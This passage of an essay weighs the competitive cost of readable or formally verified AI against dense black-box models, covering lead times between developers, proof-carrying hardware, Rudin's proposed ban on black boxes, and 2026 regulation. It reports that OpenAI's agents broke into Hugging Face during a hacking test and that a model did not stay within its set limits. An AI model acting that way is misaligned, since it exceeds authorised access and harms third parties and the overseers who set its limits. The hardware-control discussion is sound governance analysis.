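The rate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper looks at models that reached a given benchmark score with less training compute than any earlier model, which reflects the progress of a developer who is catching up. Some of this gain may come from training on the answers of stronger models. Developers of sparse models could do that too, so the bottom row may be realistic for them.

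But the true delay could also be much longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. Its own experiments with very small models found that the gain could be as low as 20 times in ten years, or 1.35 times a year. At that rate, making up a factor of 100 takes about 15 years, and the slower rate may apply because the sparse models built so far are small. Most of the gain at larger scales came from switching from an older type of network to the transformer. OpenAI's sparse models are transformers, so they already benefit from that change. If the next big improvement doesn't suit sparse training, the efficiency gap will grow.

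The formula also covers only training. Running a sparse model costs more by the same factor, so an answer that costs one cent from a dense model would cost $1 to $10 from a sparse one. If developers could extract code from the sparse model, running that code instead might avoid this expense.

### Why waiting does not close the gap

Dense models keep improving while sparse models catch up with today's. If every new method helps both equally, the cost factor stays at 100. With a threefold gain each year, a sparse model trained in 2030 would match a dense model trained on the same budget in late 2025 or early 2026, a lag of about four years. Only a lower cost factor can shorten that lag, for example through better training methods or chips designed for sparse models.

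Growing compute budgets don't narrow the gap in ability either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If both developers increase their compute at this rate, and methods improve threefold a year, their effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The lag for a factor of 100 is then $\ln 100 / \ln 15$, or 1.7 years instead of 4.2. But each year brings more progress, so users would notice the same difference in ability.

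A developer could try to make up for the alignment tax by using 100 times as much compute as its rivals. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the industry needs almost three years to increase its compute that much, so the developer would have to use as much compute now as its rivals expect to use in almost three years, just to match them.

### The leads that developers have

Hubinger's test is whether a team can adopt a method without losing its lead, and current leads are short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress. Ho and colleagues conclude that several leading companies are probably only a few months apart.

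Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a similar comparison in May 2026. OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI equates to four months. By that conversion, Meta was about two months behind OpenAI.

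The gap between open and closed models may be somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in hacking and other cyber skills, as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It adds that faulty hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests. Eight months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for general ability.

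A lag of 2.6 to 6.3 years is 8 to 19 times as long as four months, and even the 1.1-year lag under MIRI's rate is more than three times as long. A lag of 2.6 years is slightly longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A company that switched entirely to sparse models would fall behind its commercial rivals and behind models that people can download for free.

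The same formula gives the largest alignment tax that a leader could bear without being overtaken. A developer four months ahead can use up to $g^{1/3}$ times as much compute, which is 1.4 times if methods improve 3 times a year. If methods improve 6 times a year and budgets also grow 5 times a year, the limit is 3.1 times. Nobody has built a capable language model that people can read from input to output with a compute multiple anywhere near this small.

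Extraction and proof also take time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days to verify their small kernel, even though its code already existed, and closed models lead open ones by only slightly longer than that. Their next project should go faster, but a program that did a frontier model's job would be far longer than the kernel.

### What developers have paid so far

Consumer lending is a large industry in which many companies use readable models. US law has required lenders since the 1970s to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and scorecards and logistic regression make those reasons easy to find. If loan data resemble the average dataset on TabArena, a lender with a good readable model performs almost as well as it would with boosted trees, but would have about 17% less error with the best foundation model. Lenders accept the higher error partly because the law applies to all of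 them, so the case is better evidence that mandates work than that companies would use readable models voluntarily. The law requires reasons but not a readable model, and some lenders use black boxes and work out the reasons afterwards.

Developers of the most powerful networks have delayed work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported,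 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits the company had set.

These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue. They show that a leading developer will sometimes hold back its best model, contrary to some versions of the argument about competition. But the delays were short. By the same formula, two weeks is equivalent to between 4% and 14% more compute, depending on how fast methods and budgets grow. OpenAI could also still sell its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. And it acted after its own agents had misbehaved, whereas verified code would require a developer to accept the alignment tax before anything had gone wrong.

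The adoption of COMPAS shows that a low tax is not enough. US courts kept using COMPAS although the free three-rule model was equally accurate and would have saved them the licence fee. The seller would have lost money if they had switched. Rudin argues that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its customers used a simple public model, so nobody has a business reason to promote one. The company also doesn't suffer when a typing mistake in a complicated form keeps somebody in prison. She adds that many organizations have no analyst who knows how to build a readable model.

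In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge not to develop more powerful models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The alignment tax here was delay, which the company decided in advance not to accept while rivals were close. The new policy applies Hubinger's idea of training competitiveness. Anthropic still accepts some delay, since it said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

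A developer that has accepted delays of weeks might accept a verified component that adds a similar delay. There is no comparable evidence that any leading developer would accept falling years behind its competitors.

### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro would take the choice away from developers by having powerful chips run only code that carries a valid proof. If every manufacturer in the world has to build chips this way, a developer can't gain an advantage by skipping the proof, and users can't move to a stronger unverified system because it won't run. Tegmark and Omohundro want to start by controlling nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run powerful AI, the factories that make those chips, and their suppliers.

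Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why developers left to themselves would produce too little safety. They describe this kind of competition as a social dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. A company that spends $10 billion on safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with eight billion people. Humanity might therefore sensibly pay far more than any company would, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that survival justifies spending trillions of dollars.

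This reply is correct, but the size of the tax still matters. If verified systems lag by four years, a government that secretly ignores the rule gains four years on everyone who obeys it, whereas a one-month lead is hardly worth the risk of cheating. A lower tax therefore makes an agreement easier to reach and enforce.

Algorithmic progress also makes it harder to control AI through hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a job that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 120 in four years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. A rule that covered only data centres would soon miss systems as capable as those it was written for, and people would find a rule that covered every powerful home computer much harder to accept.

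Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Apple and Intel chips have protected areas that store secret keys, and some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro list the rest among their open problems, including a proof that a device would notice every physically possible attack. They mention a published attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip slowly charges until it opens a back door. Ordinary chips already in use would also have to be replaced or monitored, because people could otherwise keep running unproved code on them.

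The chips would enforce only the specification people gave them. If regulators required only that a program always finishes and returns a list of the right length, the chips would accept a neural network written out as code. If they required a proof that the system never helps anyone make a weapon, the chips would reject every current chatbot and probably every program that could replace one, because nobody knows how to write that requirement formally.

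Training also needs an exception, because Tegmark and Omohundro want neural networks to discover the algorithms, so somebody would run powerful unproved networks on some of the chips. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could use them, so a rule that covered only deployment would not have prevented the attack.

### Barring black boxes that have a readable equal

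Rudin proposes, more modestly, that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box might then count as false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, a government or charity could pay the creator of an interpretable model a lump sum and publish the model. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

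The rule fits COMPAS well because it would remove the obstacle there, which was the seller's profit and not a loss of accuracy. It might also cover some credit scores, as Rudin hopes.

However, the ban no longer applies once the black box is more accurate. Read strictly, it would permit a black box with an AUC of 0.9001 if the best readable model had 0.9000. A regulator could set a margin, for example one point of AUC, but someone would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable model, which is the question Rudin's rule was supposed to avoid. Her rule would also cover fewer cases as black boxes improve. An additive model that counted as equal to the best black box in 2018 may be less accurate than a foundation model in 2026.

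A seller also has a reason to build a poor readable model for the comparison, because a larger measured gap protects its product. The reporting rule has the same weakness, but it gives outsiders a number they can challenge by building a better model. No readable model currently does the job of a chatbot or agent, so for those products the ban would never apply and the report would be blank.

### The law in late 2026

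None of the main measures that governments adopted or announced in 2026 requires readable models or proofs. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires that users can interpret a system's output, but a black box with an explanation attached may satisfy this. Rudin had already criticized the EU's data protection law for leaving unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate or complete. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

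President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, takes effect in January 2027, but a single state can't set the rules for chips worldwide.

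A worldwide hardware standard would need at least the United States and China to take part. In September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026), though they later called the talks by different names. This is much less than inspecting each other's chip factories, although arms-control agreements have also begun with hotlines and talks.

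Developers may be more open to binding rules than their governments are. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). A company that would lose customers by accepting the alignment tax alone has a good reason to ask that everyone accept it. But OpenAI asked for safety rules in general, and there is no sign that it would support a rule that kept its own networks off the market.

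A government could start by applying Rudin's rule to verified code, refusing to buy an unverified program when a verified one does the same job equally well. Cryptographic libraries would be an obvious first case, because verified versions already run in Firefox and the Linux kernel. The rule would cover more software as AI systems wrote more proofs. It would not affect chatbots or agents, which have no verified alternatives.
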